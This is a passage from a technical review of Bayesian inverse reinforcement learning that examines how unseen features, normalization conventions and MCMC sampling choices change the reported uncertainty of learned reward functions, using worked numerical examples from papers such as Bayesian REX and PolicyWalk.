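- The robot sees 50 raw numbers per cell and has no lava indicator. The written reward is a linear function fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and targets.
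- The robot sees the same raw numbers, but the written reward depends on a classifier that sorts every cell into dirt, grass or target.

The robot that used the posterior avoided lava more reliably than the literal one. In the condition with two sensors, the uncertainty comes from features that always occurred together. Suppose each weight has an N(0, 1) prior, and we know from the design environment that the two sensors' weights for a target add up to 2 and their weights for grass add up to −1. An ordinary target is worth exactly 2. The value of a lava cell is the sum of one sensor's weight for grass and the other's weight for a target, so it has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

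With raw observations, the robot can be uncertain about lava without having any concept of it. We ignore observation noise and suppose that the numbers for lava differ from those for familiar terrain partly in a direction in which dirt, grass and targets never differ from one another. The design environment doesn't inform the weight in that direction. If this part of the difference has length 3 and the weights have N(0, 1) priors, the reward of a lava cell has a standard deviation of at least 3.

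The classifier made the task much harder for every method. It was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target, and the inference had to approximate the classifier's behavior with a linear reward.

These results depend on both the posterior and the planner. With a prior centered on zero, the posterior assigns equal probability to lava being a treasure or a hazard, and the robot avoids it only because it plans for the worst case.

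### Features the demonstrator neglected

Two 2026 papers from the same group are about features that do vary in the demonstrations but that the demonstrator paid no attention to. The main example in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) is a person teaching a robot arm to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and moves it past a laptop at varying distances, although the distance matters to them.

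Merker and colleagues replace the single rationality coefficient with one for each feature, so that a trajectory has probability proportional to exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ). If βᵢ is zero, the likelihood doesn't depend on wᵢ. In a standard model with one β for all features, inconsistent behavior instead counts as evidence that a feature hardly matters.

Suppose the person chooses 100 times between two routes that differ only in how close they pass to the laptop, and takes the nearer one 50 times. With an N(0, 1) prior and β = 1, the posterior for the laptop's weight is about 0 ± 0.20. If the person wasn't paying attention to the laptop, the correct posterior is still 0 ± 1. We cannot tell from the demonstrations alone whether the person was indifferent or distracted, so the narrow posterior depends on assuming that they were paying attention.

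Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by comparing how much each feature varies across demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where an agent does or does not optimize it. High variation only suggests that a feature was neglected, so the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 participants, the extra demonstrations improved the learned reward when the robot named the neglected feature. The extra demonstrations made the reward slightly worse on average when the robot gave no guidance or only showed its current behavior.

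The follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), edits the posterior directly. It keeps what the demonstrations revealed about well-demonstrated features, but resets the distribution for neglected ones to flat. This flat distribution is proper because the weight vector's length is at most 1. The robot then asks people to choose between two trajectories at a time.

After five such questions in simulation, the edited posterior led to 13.0% better performance than the unedited one, averaged over 20 configurations. The largest gain in any configuration was 30.8%, after four questions. Merker and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to removing the misleading signal from the demonstrations. This result is fairly direct evidence that a wide posterior for a neglected feature is a better starting point than a wrongly narrow one.

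If the robot flags a well-demonstrated feature by mistake, the edit discards useful evidence, and performance suffers until the answers replace that evidence. The method also concentrates the weights of some features near zero because a language model classified them as irrelevant to the task. The posterior for such a feature is narrow because of that classification, but it would look the same if the demonstrations had shown the feature to be irrelevant.

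Both papers assume that someone has supplied a list of candidate features. Neither method can flag a feature that is not on the list.

### Features missing from the representation

Leaving lava off the list of features is equivalent to fixing its weight at zero. The robot then assigns a lava cell that otherwise resembles dirt the same reward as dirt, with the same small uncertainty, and more demonstrations on dirt shrink that uncertainty further.

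Leaving a feature out of the model can also distort the weights on the others. If a demonstrator avoids puddles and most puddles lie on grass, a model with a feature for grass and none for puddles will infer that the demonstrator dislikes grass. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* observes that a smaller set of features makes a reward easier to identify. As with state-only rewards, though, part of that gain comes from assuming that the omitted features don't affect the reward.

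Sometimes the representation contains the relevant information in a form that the reward function can't use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method would probably fail if Lavaland described terrain by its red, green and blue values. Suppose grass is green, a target is yellow and lava is red. Yellow is red plus green, so in a linear reward the value of lava equals the value of a target minus the value of grass. If a target is worth 1 and grass is worth −0.2, lava must be worth 1.2, and the posterior would put all its probability on lava being better than the target.

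*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats IRL with incomplete features as a separate version of the problem, in which the learner must find the missing features along with the reward. It describes the usual assumption of a complete feature set as often unrealistic.

### Learned features

Many recent methods learn the features with a neural network. The network turns an image of the state into a list of numbers φ(s), and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Whether the posterior is uncertain about lava then depends on how the network represents lava.

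The difference in reward between lava and dirt is w · (φ(lava) − φ(dirt)), so even with the same demonstrations, its posterior depends on how the network represents the two terrains. If the network maps both to the same numbers, the difference is zero for every w, and the posterior has no uncertainty about it. If lava differs from dirt by 0.1 in one otherwise unused feature, and that feature's weight has an N(0, 1) prior, the standard deviation is 0.1. If the network had learned to represent the same difference as 1, the standard deviation would be 1.

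A network trained only on demonstrations has little reason to represent something that never varies in them. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) describe a version of this problem in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, which presents a method that learns from demonstrations ranked from worse to better. They warn that features trained only to reproduce these rankings may miss what matters for the true reward, so they also train the network to predict the agent's actions, the next state and the time between two states, and to reconstruct the image. But all of these tasks use the demonstrations as data, so they encourage a richer description of familiar states without ensuring a useful description of unfamiliar ones.

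After this training, Brown and colleagues freeze the network and compute a posterior only over the weights of its 64 output features. They can then draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, but the posterior leaves out uncertainty about the features themselves. Bajgar and colleagues, who train their network and posterior together, note that their network is trained only on the states it receives. They recommend adding states from non-expert behavior, because uncertainty estimates are most useful in states the expert never visited.

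Brown and colleagues had both a success and a failure on the video game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball to destroy rows of bricks. The best of their 12 demonstrations scored only 32 points. They evaluated two policies whose behavior the demonstrations did not cover. The first scored 401, far more than any demonstrator. Its predicted return had a mean of 98 but a 5th percentile of −370. That much uncertainty was appropriate because the policy reached rows of bricks the demonstrators had never hit.

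The second policy never released the ball and scored 0. Its 5th percentile under the posterior was 1.0, higher than the 0.5 of a weak player that scored 1.9 points on average.

Brown and colleagues added one ranked example of each policy and repeated the inference. The 5th percentile rose to 289 for the strong policy and fell to −13.5 for the one that never released the ball. Changing only the weights on the learned features separated the two policies, so the network had already encoded a difference between them, but the original rankings had not constrained the relevant weights. If the network had given both policies the same feature values, no further rankings could have separated them.

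## How do normalization conventions change the reported uncertainty?

When many rewards explain the same behavior, authors usually apply a normalization convention, which picks one reward to report from each set of behaviorally equivalent rewards. The width of the posterior they publish then depends on the convention as well as on the demonstrations.

### What each convention fixes

Econometricians often set the reward of one action to zero in every state, for instance the action of doing nothing. van der Laan and colleagues treat this as a special case of a broader rule, which fixes the average reward in each state under a reference policy ν:

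Σ_a ν(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s), where the analyst chooses ν and g.

When g is zero, a policy ν that always picks the same action gives that action a reward of zero, and one that picks all actions equally often makes the rewards in each state sum to zero. The analyst can also fix the long-run value of following ν from each state, which amounts to a particular choice of g. For soft-optimal demonstrators, any such rule removes the shaping ambiguity and leaves one reward.

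Other conventions fix the scale. Unit L2 length requires the squares of the rewards or weights to sum to one, and unit L1 length requires their absolute values to sum to one. Rewards can also be rescaled to range from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by the gap between the lowest and the highest. Reward distances such as EPIC and STARC compare canonical forms, so shaping and rescaling do not count as differences.

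| Convention | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One action's reward is zero in every state | Shaping | Scale |
| Known average reward in each state | Shaping | Scale |
| Unit L1 or L2 length | Scale | Shaping, including added constants |
| Range of 0 to 1 | Scale and an added constant | All other shaping |
| Canonical forms in EPIC and STARC | Shaping and scale | Nothing within these two kinds of change |

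A normalization rule that fixes only the scale does not give equivalent rewards the same representative. For example, the rewards (1, 0) and (101, 100) lead a Boltzmann demonstrator to the same choices, but dividing each by its L2 length leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into (0.711, 0.704). If β stays at 1, the predicted probability of choosing action a under the second reward falls from 73% to 50.2%. The rule therefore has to remove the additive constant before dividing by the length.

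Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, finds that a baseline is also needed when an agent's change in behavior is exactly a Bayesian update on new information. The update determines how much the information favors one action over another, but an outside convention must set the absolute level of reward in each context.

### One posterior under three conventions

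Take the two-action example after a thousand choices, 70% of them a, with β = 1. The demonstrations have established that d = r_a − r_b is 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The analyst can report this posterior in several ways:

| Convention | r_a | r_b | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with N(0, 1) priors | 0.42 ± 0.71 | −0.42 ± 0.71 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| r_b = 0 | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 0 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
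| r_a = 0 | 0 | −0.85 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |
| r_a + r_b = 0 | 0.42 ± 0.035 | −0.42 ± 0.035 | 0.85 ± 0.07 |

If d has standard deviation s, then r_a has standard deviation s, zero or s/2 under the three conventions, although the analyst knows the same thing each time. The zero arises because the analyst chose to measure rewards relative to r_a, and it is not evidence that the demonstrator is indifferent to a.

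For a general reference policy that picks a with probability w, the rule w r_a + (1 − w) r_b = g gives

r_a = g + (1 − w)d and r_b = g − wd.

The action with more weight in the average therefore looks more certain. If g is an estimate, its error adds to both rewards, and an analyst who treats g as known leaves that error out of the reported uncertainty.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proposes estimating g from a separate record of outcomes, such as those of patients under standard care. When the people in that record follow the demonstrator's policy, the natural reference policy is the demonstrator's own. In the two-action example, w is then P(a), which rises with d. If the demonstrator chooses a 78% of the time, a small increase in d raises w just enough to leave (1 − w)d almost unchanged, so nearly all the uncertainty about the difference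 falls on r_b. After a thousand choices, with g known exactly, the standard deviation is 0.001 for r_a and 0.077 for r_b.

The choice of anchor matters most when the demonstrator rarely takes the anchor action. Suppose a demonstrator makes 1,000 choices among three actions, choosing a 495 times, b 495 times and c 10 times. If c is the anchor, the rewards of a and b each have a standard deviation of about 0.32, with a correlation of 0.98. If b is the anchor, the reward of a has a standard deviation of 0.064. Anchoring on c makes both rewards look uncertain because c was chosen only ten times, even though the demonstrations identify the difference between a and b well.

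Estimation is also harder when the demonstrator rarely takes the anchor action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares its method, GenPQR, with an earlier one that requires a fixed anchor action. GenPQR is more stable when that action is rare, because it can share information across actions.

### Conventions when actions have consequences

In the one-step example, every convention gives the same uncertainty for the difference between a and b. This is no longer true when actions affect later states, because shaping can then change the difference between two immediate rewards.

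van der Laan and colleagues give a formula for the normalized reward of a soft-optimal demonstrator, with the temperature α set to 1. First, take log π(a | s) as a provisional reward and subtract g(s). Next, compute the Q-values q(s, a) of following ν under that reward. The normalized reward is then

r(s, a) = g(s) + q(s, a) − Σ_a' ν(a' | s) q(s, a').

Return to the stay-or-switch environment with γ = 0.9. Suppose a soft-optimal demonstrator makes a thousand choices in each state and stays 73% of the time in both. Each state's log-odds of staying is then 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.071. Putting this uncertainty through the formula gives the following results for state 1:

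| Convention in both states | Staying | Switching | Staying minus switching | Always staying minus always switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is zero | 1.00 ± 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 ± 0.05 | 10 ± 0.5 |
| Staying is zero | 0 | −1.00 ± 0.30 | 1.00 ± 0.30 | 10 ± 0.5 |
| Sum is zero | 0.50 ± 0.03 | −0.50 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 10 ± 0.5 |

The difference between the two immediate rewards is almost six times as uncertain when the analyst anchors on staying as when they anchor on switching. As before, a potential that slightly changes a reward for staying changes the rewards for switching far more, so holding staying at zero turns small errors in the two log-odds into much larger errors in the rewards for switching. The last column is the same in every row because shaping cannot affect its comparison of long-run values under the same dynamics.

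A reader who saw only the second row might ask for more demonstrations to pin down the reward for switching, while a reader who saw only the first might think the analyst already knew enough. If they compared policies in this environment, both would get the same posterior.

In the econometric version of the model, where random taste shocks explain the variation in choices, Q-values also depend on the convention for the mean of the shocks. Kang shows that changing this mean shifts all Q-values by a constant without changing the policy. With γ = 0.9, replacing mean-zero shocks with standard Gumbel shocks, whose mean is 0.577, raises every reported Q-value by 5.2, even when the rewards are the same.

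### Normalizing before or after inference

An analyst can compute the posterior first and then normalize each sampled reward. With conventions that fix a zero point, this changes how each reward is described but not the choice probabilities it implies, and the analyst can switch to another convention later. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that one reward that fits the behavior is enough to compute any other normalization, without solving the inference problem again.

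Imposing the convention before inference changes the prior, and this can alter conclusions about the identified part. Suppose an analyst likes N(0, 1) priors and sees seven choices of a out of ten, with β = 1:

| Setup | Prior on d | Posterior for d |
|---|---|---|
| Independent N(0, 1) priors, convention applied afterwards | N(0, 2) | 0.74 ± 0.63 |
| r_b fixed at 0, N(0, 1) prior on r_a | N(0, 1) | 0.61 ± 0.56 |
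| r_b fixed at −r_a, N(0, 1) prior on r_a | N(0, 4) | 0.83 ± 0.67 |

The three analysts have the same data and what looks like the same prior, but they disagree about d. A thousand choices would make the disagreement negligible, but in a weakly informed direction it could persist with much more data. Analysts can avoid it by choosing a prior for d directly and working out the corresponding prior in each parameterization.

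Conventions that fix the scale need more care, even when they are applied after inference. Dividing a sampled reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best under that sample, but it changes how much the sample counts in an average. Suppose the posterior gives probability 0.4 to d = 4 and 0.6 to d = −1. The mean of d is 1, so a is better on average. If the analyst first divides each sample by the absolute value of d, the values become 1 and −1, the mean becomes −0.2, and b looks better.

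The right average depends on whether the original scale was meaningful. If the analyst had good reason to choose that β, then d = 4 describes a stronger preference than d = −1, and dividing discards that information. If the choice of β was arbitrary, the original average was partly arbitrary too.

When there are two actions, normalizing rewards to a range of 0 to 1 turns every sample into either (1, 0) or (0, 1). With the first setup in the table above, the posterior probability that d is positive is 0.88, so r_a has a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.32. After a thousand choices in the same proportions, r_a is 1 in almost every sample, so its standard deviation is almost zero. The posterior for d still has a standard deviation of 0.07, but the normalized rewards show only which action is better.

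### Unit length with many features

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of 64 features, and the prior is uniform over weight vectors of L2 length one. The squares of the weights sum to one, so each square averages 1/64 and each weight has a standard deviation of 0.125.

Now let the demonstrations inform 14 of the weights and never involve the other 50. If the 64 weights had independent priors, the 50 unseen ones would keep their prior standard deviations whatever happened. Under the length constraint, they have to share whatever squared length the informed weights leave over:

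| Share of squared length in the 14 informed weights | SD of each unseen weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.141 |
| 22% (the prior average) | 0.125 |
| 50% | 0.100 |
| 90% | 0.045 |
| 99% | 0.014 |

In the last row, the remaining 0.01 is spread over 50 weights, so each has a standard deviation of √(0.01/50), or about 0.014. This is nine times smaller than before the demonstrations. No demonstration involved those features, so the reduction comes entirely from the constraint. If one of the 50 features marks lava, the robot's posterior now gives lava a weight of about zero with near certainty.

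The first row has the opposite problem. If the demonstrator seems to care little about the features in the demonstrations, the constraint forces the unseen weights to be large as a group. The model cannot represent a demonstrator who is indifferent to everything, because a weight vector of length one cannot be zero.

The squeeze is possible because, with β fixed, the likelihood depends on the sizes of the informed weights. If the demonstrator is more consistent than weights of length one would predict at the assumed β, the posterior shifts as much of the length as possible into the informed weights. Bounded priors fail in a similar way when the truth lies outside the bounds. The 99% case is extreme, however, with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴ under the uniform prior, so reaching it would take a very large number of consistent choices. A share of 50% needs far less data and already reduces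 each unseen weight's standard deviation by a fifth.

Dividing samples by their length after inference can also produce small numbers for unseen weights, but the analyst still has the original samples, in which those weights are as uncertain as they were under the prior.

### The constraints in Bayesian REX

Brown and colleagues use unit L2 length in Bayesian REX, their method for learning from ranked demonstrations. The probability that a person ranks trajectory j above trajectory i is

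exp(βR(τ_j)) / (exp(βR(τ_i)) + exp(βR(τ_j))),

where R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. In the video game experiments, they set β to 1 and rescale each proposed weight vector to length one before computing its likelihood. The constraint is therefore part of the inference. With 64 learned features, the calculation above applies to any direction that the rankings leave uninformed.

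Brown and colleagues say they use unit length to address some of the ill-posedness of IRL and to compare policies on a fixed scale. But the length and β together also determine how consistent the rankings are assumed to be. In their small grid experiments, where the true weights come from a unit L1 ball, they use β = 50. A return difference of 0.1 then produces the right ranking 99.3% of the time, compared with 52% at β = 1.

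*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) describes an earlier version of the method, which used 65 features and gave the weights unit L1 length. If one feature has all the weight, its weight is 1 under either an L1 or an L2 rule. If the weight is spread equally over all 65 features, each gets 0.124 under the L2 rule but 0.015 under the L1 rule, so returns are about one-eighth as large. At a fixed β, a difference in return that gives 98% agreement with the rankings under the L2 rule gives only 62% under the L1 rule. When the rankings are consistent, the L1 rule therefore favors rewards that depend on few features, even with a uniform prior.

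Brown and Niekum caution that they do not know the scale of the true reward, so their results are most useful for comparing policies. The same caution applies to comparing posterior widths between the two versions of the method.

Bayesian REX also requires the lowest-ranked demonstration to have a nonnegative return. (The printed formula for this prior requires an exponential to be negative, which is impossible, but the text makes the intention clear.) Brown and colleagues argue that this constraint only shifts the range of returns, because the ranking likelihood is invariant to affine transformations of the reward, which multiply it by a positive number and add a constant. Their own formula contradicts this claim of invariance in two ways.

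Rescaling the reward changes the likelihood when β is fixed, just as it does for Boltzmann choices. Their experiments use 66 rankings. If the two returns in each ranking differ by 1, doubling the reward makes the data about 220,000 times more probable.

Adding a constant c to the reward of every state adds c times a trajectory's length to its return. When two trajectories are compared, these added amounts cancel only if the trajectories are equally long. In the game Beam Rider, the weakest and strongest of four partly trained policies play for about 1,373 and 2,965 steps on average. If two demonstrations differed in length by that much, adding just 0.001 to every reward would multiply the odds of preferring the longer one by 4.9.

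The constant added to every reward strongly affects predicted returns. Brown and colleagues evaluated a policy that does nothing for 99,994 steps and scores zero. Its predicted return had a mean of 102.5, above the 57.6 of the strongest partly trained policy. Subtracting 0.001 from every reward would reduce these means to 2.5 and 54.6, putting the idle policy below even the weakest of the four partly trained policies, at 15.7. The idle policy's 5th percentile, −1,557, did indicate a problem. But its high mean depended on a tiny amount of reward per step, which rankings of equal-length trajectories could not have revealed.

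Requiring the lowest-ranked demonstration to have a nonnegative return removes half of the possible weight vectors. It doesn't simply shift the rewards, because under the unit-length rule the sampler can't add a constant to a weight vector and keep the rest of the reward the same. Before any rankings are taken into account, the weight in the direction of that demonstration's summed features has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.125. The requirement changes the mean to about 0.10 and the standard deviation to 0.075.

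This extra information comes from neither the person nor the rankings, so its effect on the posterior should count as part of the prior. Any policy whose average features match those of the worst demonstration must now have a nonnegative predicted return, which grows the longer the policy plays. That may contribute to the high mean returns of some idle policies, though a ranking in which better demonstrations are also longer would have a similar effect. Brown and colleagues wanted rewards that would work well in later training, and a constraint like this can help with that.

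### Canonical forms

Canonical forms help measure how far apart two sampled rewards are. Without one, two samples that differ only by shaping can look very different.

This problem arises in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (2020), by Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues. Their algorithm searches for rewards that fit the demonstrations, and it predicts how well an untried reward will fit from nearby rewards it has already tried. A standard distance measure worked badly because rewards with distant parameters could have exactly the same likelihood. In their grid example, one parameter adds a constant to every reward, so changing it affects the distance but not the fit.

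Balakrishnan and colleagues replace each reward by a number computed from a demonstrated trajectory τ and a set of randomly sampled trajectories τ' with the same start and length:

ρ(R) = exp(R(τ)) / (exp(R(τ)) + Σ_τ' exp(R(τ'))).

With several demonstrations, each reward becomes a list of such numbers. Over L steps, the shaping rewards again add up to γ^L Φ(s_L) − Φ(s₀). All the trajectories start in the same state, so Φ(s₀) cancels. The term γ^L Φ(s_L) goes to zero as L grows, and cancels exactly if all the trajectories end in the same state.

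Shaping still has some effect when short trajectories have different end states. If the potentials of two end states differ by 10 and γ = 0.9, shaping changes the log-odds between the trajectories by 1.2 after 20 steps and by 0.05 after 50.

The projection does not remove scale, so doubling the reward generally changes ρ. This is appropriate when the model fixes how strongly returns affect behavior. If the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, however, rewards that differ only by a positive scale factor are equivalent, yet they would generally have different values of ρ.

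The spread of a posterior in canonical form reflects uncertainty only about the parts of the reward that the form keeps. In the stay-or-switch environment, unlimited demonstrations left the individual rewards uncertain, but their standard deviations all become zero under a convention that removes shaping. The canonical form is useful for judging whether more demonstrations of the same kind would help, but an analyst who plans to use the rewards in another environment needs the uncertainty it leaves out.

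### Predictions in a changed environment

A convention that doesn't affect behavior in one environment can change predictions in another. Van der Laan and colleagues note that once the dynamics or the discount factor change, the differences between policy values generally depend on which compatible reward is used. If an action now leads to a different state, its old shaping term still adds the potential of the state it used to lead to, so the potentials no longer cancel.

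Suppose a soft-optimal firm with α = 1 and γ = 0.9 can enter or leave a market. The first column below shows its true payoffs. An analyst who does not observe the resale value of the firm's equipment sets the payoff on exit to zero. The analyst also sets the payoff of staying out to zero, which is correct. With unlimited data, the analyst then infers the payoffs in the second column.

| | True payoff | Payoff with exit set to zero |
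|---|---|---|
| Operating for one period | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exiting | 5 | 0 |
| Entering | −8 | −3.5 |
| Staying out | 0 | 0 |

Under the normalization, the estimated cost of entry is the true cost of 8 minus 4.5, the discounted resale value of the equipment. The estimated profit is lower than the true profit by 0.5, the cost of delaying the sale by one period. The payoffs in both columns predict the same behavior, and the posterior under the convention becomes arbitrarily narrow as data accumulate.

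Now suppose that the government bans entry, or that the firm's license expires at the end of the period, so that it will be out of the market whether or not it exits now. In each case, an active firm exits with the following probability:

| Situation | True payoffs | Exit set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Ban on entry | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| License expires | 98.2% | 37.8% |

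The ban removes an action but leaves the results of the other actions unchanged, and van der Laan and colleagues show that predictions for such restrictions do not depend on the convention. The expiry changes where continuing leads, so that both choices now have the same future and the decision depends only on the immediate payoffs. A firm with equipment worth 5 almost always sells it in time. The normalized model omits the equipment's sale value, so it predicts that the firm will usually keep operating.

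The posterior under the convention gives no warning, because it treats 37.8% as practically certain. To recover the missing uncertainty, let the resale value be X. The demonstrations then imply a profit of 0.5 + 0.1X, and the probability of exit under an expiring license is

1 / (1 + exp(0.5 − 0.9X)).

If all values of X from 0 to 10 are equally plausible given the observed behavior, the prediction ranges from 38% to nearly 100%, with an average of 89%. More data on entry and exit under the current rules cannot narrow this range, but one reliable price for used equipment could.

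*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that the normalization also has to be true if the reward itself is to be interpreted. Sometimes it is true, for example when an outside option has no immediate payoff or a separate data set records the rewards. An analyst without such evidence should keep a prior on the quantity that the convention would fix.

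## How can samplers and approximations misstate the uncertainty?

Computation can also change the width of a posterior, and this is much harder to see than the effect of a normalization convention, which a paper usually states and a reader can allow for. For anything larger than the two-action example, nobody can write down the exact posterior, so a program must sample from it or fit a simpler distribution to it. Flat directions make both harder because the posterior can be very wide along them and very narrow across them.

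### PolicyWalk

Most samplers for Bayesian IRL are Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods. An MCMC sampler repeatedly proposes a change to its current candidate reward and accepts or rejects that change. The acceptance rule makes the sampler visit each region of reward space in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run. Mixing is how quickly the sampler moves through the whole distribution.

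Ramachandran and Amir called their sampler PolicyWalk. It lays a grid with spacing δ over the space of rewards and proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a random grid point and compute the optimal policy for that reward.
2. Pick a neighboring grid point at random, which changes the reward of one state by δ.
3. Compute the current policy's Q-values under the new reward. This is cheap because the Q-values of a fixed policy are a linear function of the rewards.
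4. If some action now beats the one the policy prescribes, update the policy. The new optimal policy is usually close to the old one, so a few rounds of planning are enough.
5. Divide the posterior density of the new reward by that of the old one. Move to the new reward with this probability, or with certainty if the ratio exceeds 1. Then return to step 2.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk mixes rapidly under a uniform prior on rewards between −Rmax and Rmax. With N states and Rmax proportional to 1/N, the sampler gets within ε of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to N² log(1/ε). They say that the condition on Rmax is not really a restriction, because multiplying the rewards by a constant afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy.

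The condition matters more than that, because β and the reward's scale affect the likelihood only as a product. With 100 states, γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1/100, all Q-values lie between −0.1 and 0.1. At β = 1, a demonstrator with two actions would then choose the better one at most 55% of the time. The analyst has to raise β to describe a more reliable demonstrator, but the proof's bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with β. With one recorded choice per state, this factor is exp(4βN·Rmax/(1 − γ)), which the theorem treats as a constant. At γ = 0.9 and N·Rmax = 1, it is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, for β = 1 and e⁴⁰⁰⁰ for β = 100.

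The theorem therefore gives no practical assurance about a chain of even a few million steps. It also doesn't cover normal priors. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) adds that the theorem does not apply to infinite state spaces, and that the bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful for finite approximations of them.

### Small steps in a flat direction

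Suppose a sampler moves along a flat direction ψ whose prior is N(0, τ²), and each proposal adds normal noise with standard deviation σ. The likelihood is the same before and after the move, so it cancels from the acceptance ratio. Only the prior draws the chain back towards zero, by making the sampler reject outward moves slightly more often than inward ones. For small steps, the average pull is σ²ψ/(2τ²) per step. The correlation between the chain's position now and its position t steps later is therefore about

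exp(−σ²t / (2τ²)),

which falls to 1/e, or 37%, after 2τ²/σ² steps.

With τ = 10 and σ = 0.1, this takes 20,000 steps. In a chain of 1,000 steps, the prior has hardly any influence, and the chain behaves like a free random walk. The standard deviation of the positions it visits is about σ√(1,000/6), or 1.3, when the correct value is 10. The chain's average is also unreliable. A chain that starts at ψ = 15 gives an estimate near 15 with a standard deviation of about 1.3, which looks precise even though the demonstrations cannot identify ψ.

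A chain's effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as its correlated draws. Here it is the number of steps divided by 4τ²/σ², which equals 40,000, so a million steps are about as informative as 25 independent draws.

The same chain can sample the identified part well. If the demonstrations have determined d to within 0.2, a chain that moves d in steps of 0.1 loses most of its correlation with earlier values of d after about eight steps. The chain will therefore seem to work to an analyst who checks d or the predicted choice probabilities.

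PolicyWalk moves even more slowly along flat directions because each step changes only one state's reward. In a task that never ends, with 100 states and independent N(0, 10²) priors on their rewards, adding a constant to every reward is a flat direction. A step of 0.1 in one reward moves the average of all the rewards by 0.001. The correlation time for that average is 2Nτ²/δ², where N is the number of states, τ is the prior standard deviation and δ is the step size, which gives two million steps.

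Larger steps don't always help, because a jump in a random direction also changes the identified part of the reward. If one identified direction has a posterior standard deviation of 0.2, a sampler that proposes jumps with standard deviation 10 accepts about 2.5% of them, which is tolerable. With ten such directions, it accepts about one in 400 trillion.

Thinning, or keeping only every kth draw, does not help either. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) thins 200 draws to 50 to reduce their correlation, but it uses a gradient-based sampler, whose successive draws can be far apart. Thinning the random walk above from 1,000 draws to 50 would leave its standard deviation at about 1.3, because the discarded draws came from the same small region as the kept ones.

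### How well could Bayesian REX mix?

The same calculation applies to Bayesian REX, the method for ranked demonstrations with 64 learned features and weight vectors of length one. Its likelihood depends on the weights only through differences between the summed features of two demonstrations. In the video game experiments, Brown and colleagues use 12 demonstrations, which give 66 pairwise rankings. Those differences and the rule that the worst demonstration must have a nonnegative return can involve at most 12 directions in weight space. The other 52 or more are flat, apart from the length constraint.

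Under the uniform prior, the weight in any direction has a standard deviation of 0.125. This small range helps, because the sampler has far less distance to cover than in the example with τ = 10. Brown and colleagues draw 200,000 samples. If each proposal adds independent noise to every weight and the sampler accepts nearly all proposals, the effective sample size in a flat direction depends on the step size as follows:

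| Step size per weight | Steps until correlation falls to 37% | Effective sample size of 200,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 31,000 | 3 |
| 0.005 | 1,250 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 310 | 320 |

Rejected proposals lower these numbers in proportion. At a step size of 0.01, the chain would mix well enough to estimate means and standard deviations. Estimating the 5th percentiles that Brown and colleagues use to detect risky policies takes more draws, since only one effective draw in 20 falls below that point. At a step size of 0.005, about four effective draws would fall below it.

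A longer chain is practical here because the method sums each demonstration's features once, so evaluating a proposal takes only a few multiplications. By comparison, Brown and colleagues estimate that standard Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours of training on such a game to produce a single draw.

### Improper priors make the spread grow

Ramachandran and Amir suggest an improper prior, with the same density for every reward, for analysts who do not want to choose Rmax. In a flat direction, nothing then draws the chain back, and its spread grows with the square root of its length. With steps of 0.1, the typical standard deviation within one chain is:

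| Steps | N(0, 10²) prior | Improper prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 100,000 | 8.2 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.8 | 41 |

The columns are almost the same up to 10,000 steps, so we can't tell from a short chain whether a posterior exists. With the normal prior, a longer run approaches the correct answer of 10. The improper prior has no correct answer, so any standard deviation a paper reports for it reflects how long the sampler ran.

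Separate chains will also seem inconsistent with each other. In the stay-or-switch environment with γ = 0.9, suppose one chain's potential for state 1 has drifted 50 higher than another's. Their rewards then differ by 5 for staying in state 1, 50 for switching out of it, and 45 for switching into it, but both chains predict exactly the same choices. R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be close to 1. In the drifting direction, it would stay around 1.7 however long the chains ran.

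Chains can disagree along a flat direction while agreeing on everything the demonstrations can determine, so this disagreement does not mean that the inference has failed altogether. If the prior is proper, however, the chains have not yet covered the flat direction, and the posterior widths they report along it are too small.

### Factorized approximations are too narrow

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. The analyst picks a convenient family of distributions and finds the member q closest to the posterior, usually by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior. A common choice is the family of factorized normal distributions, which treats each reward as independent of the others.

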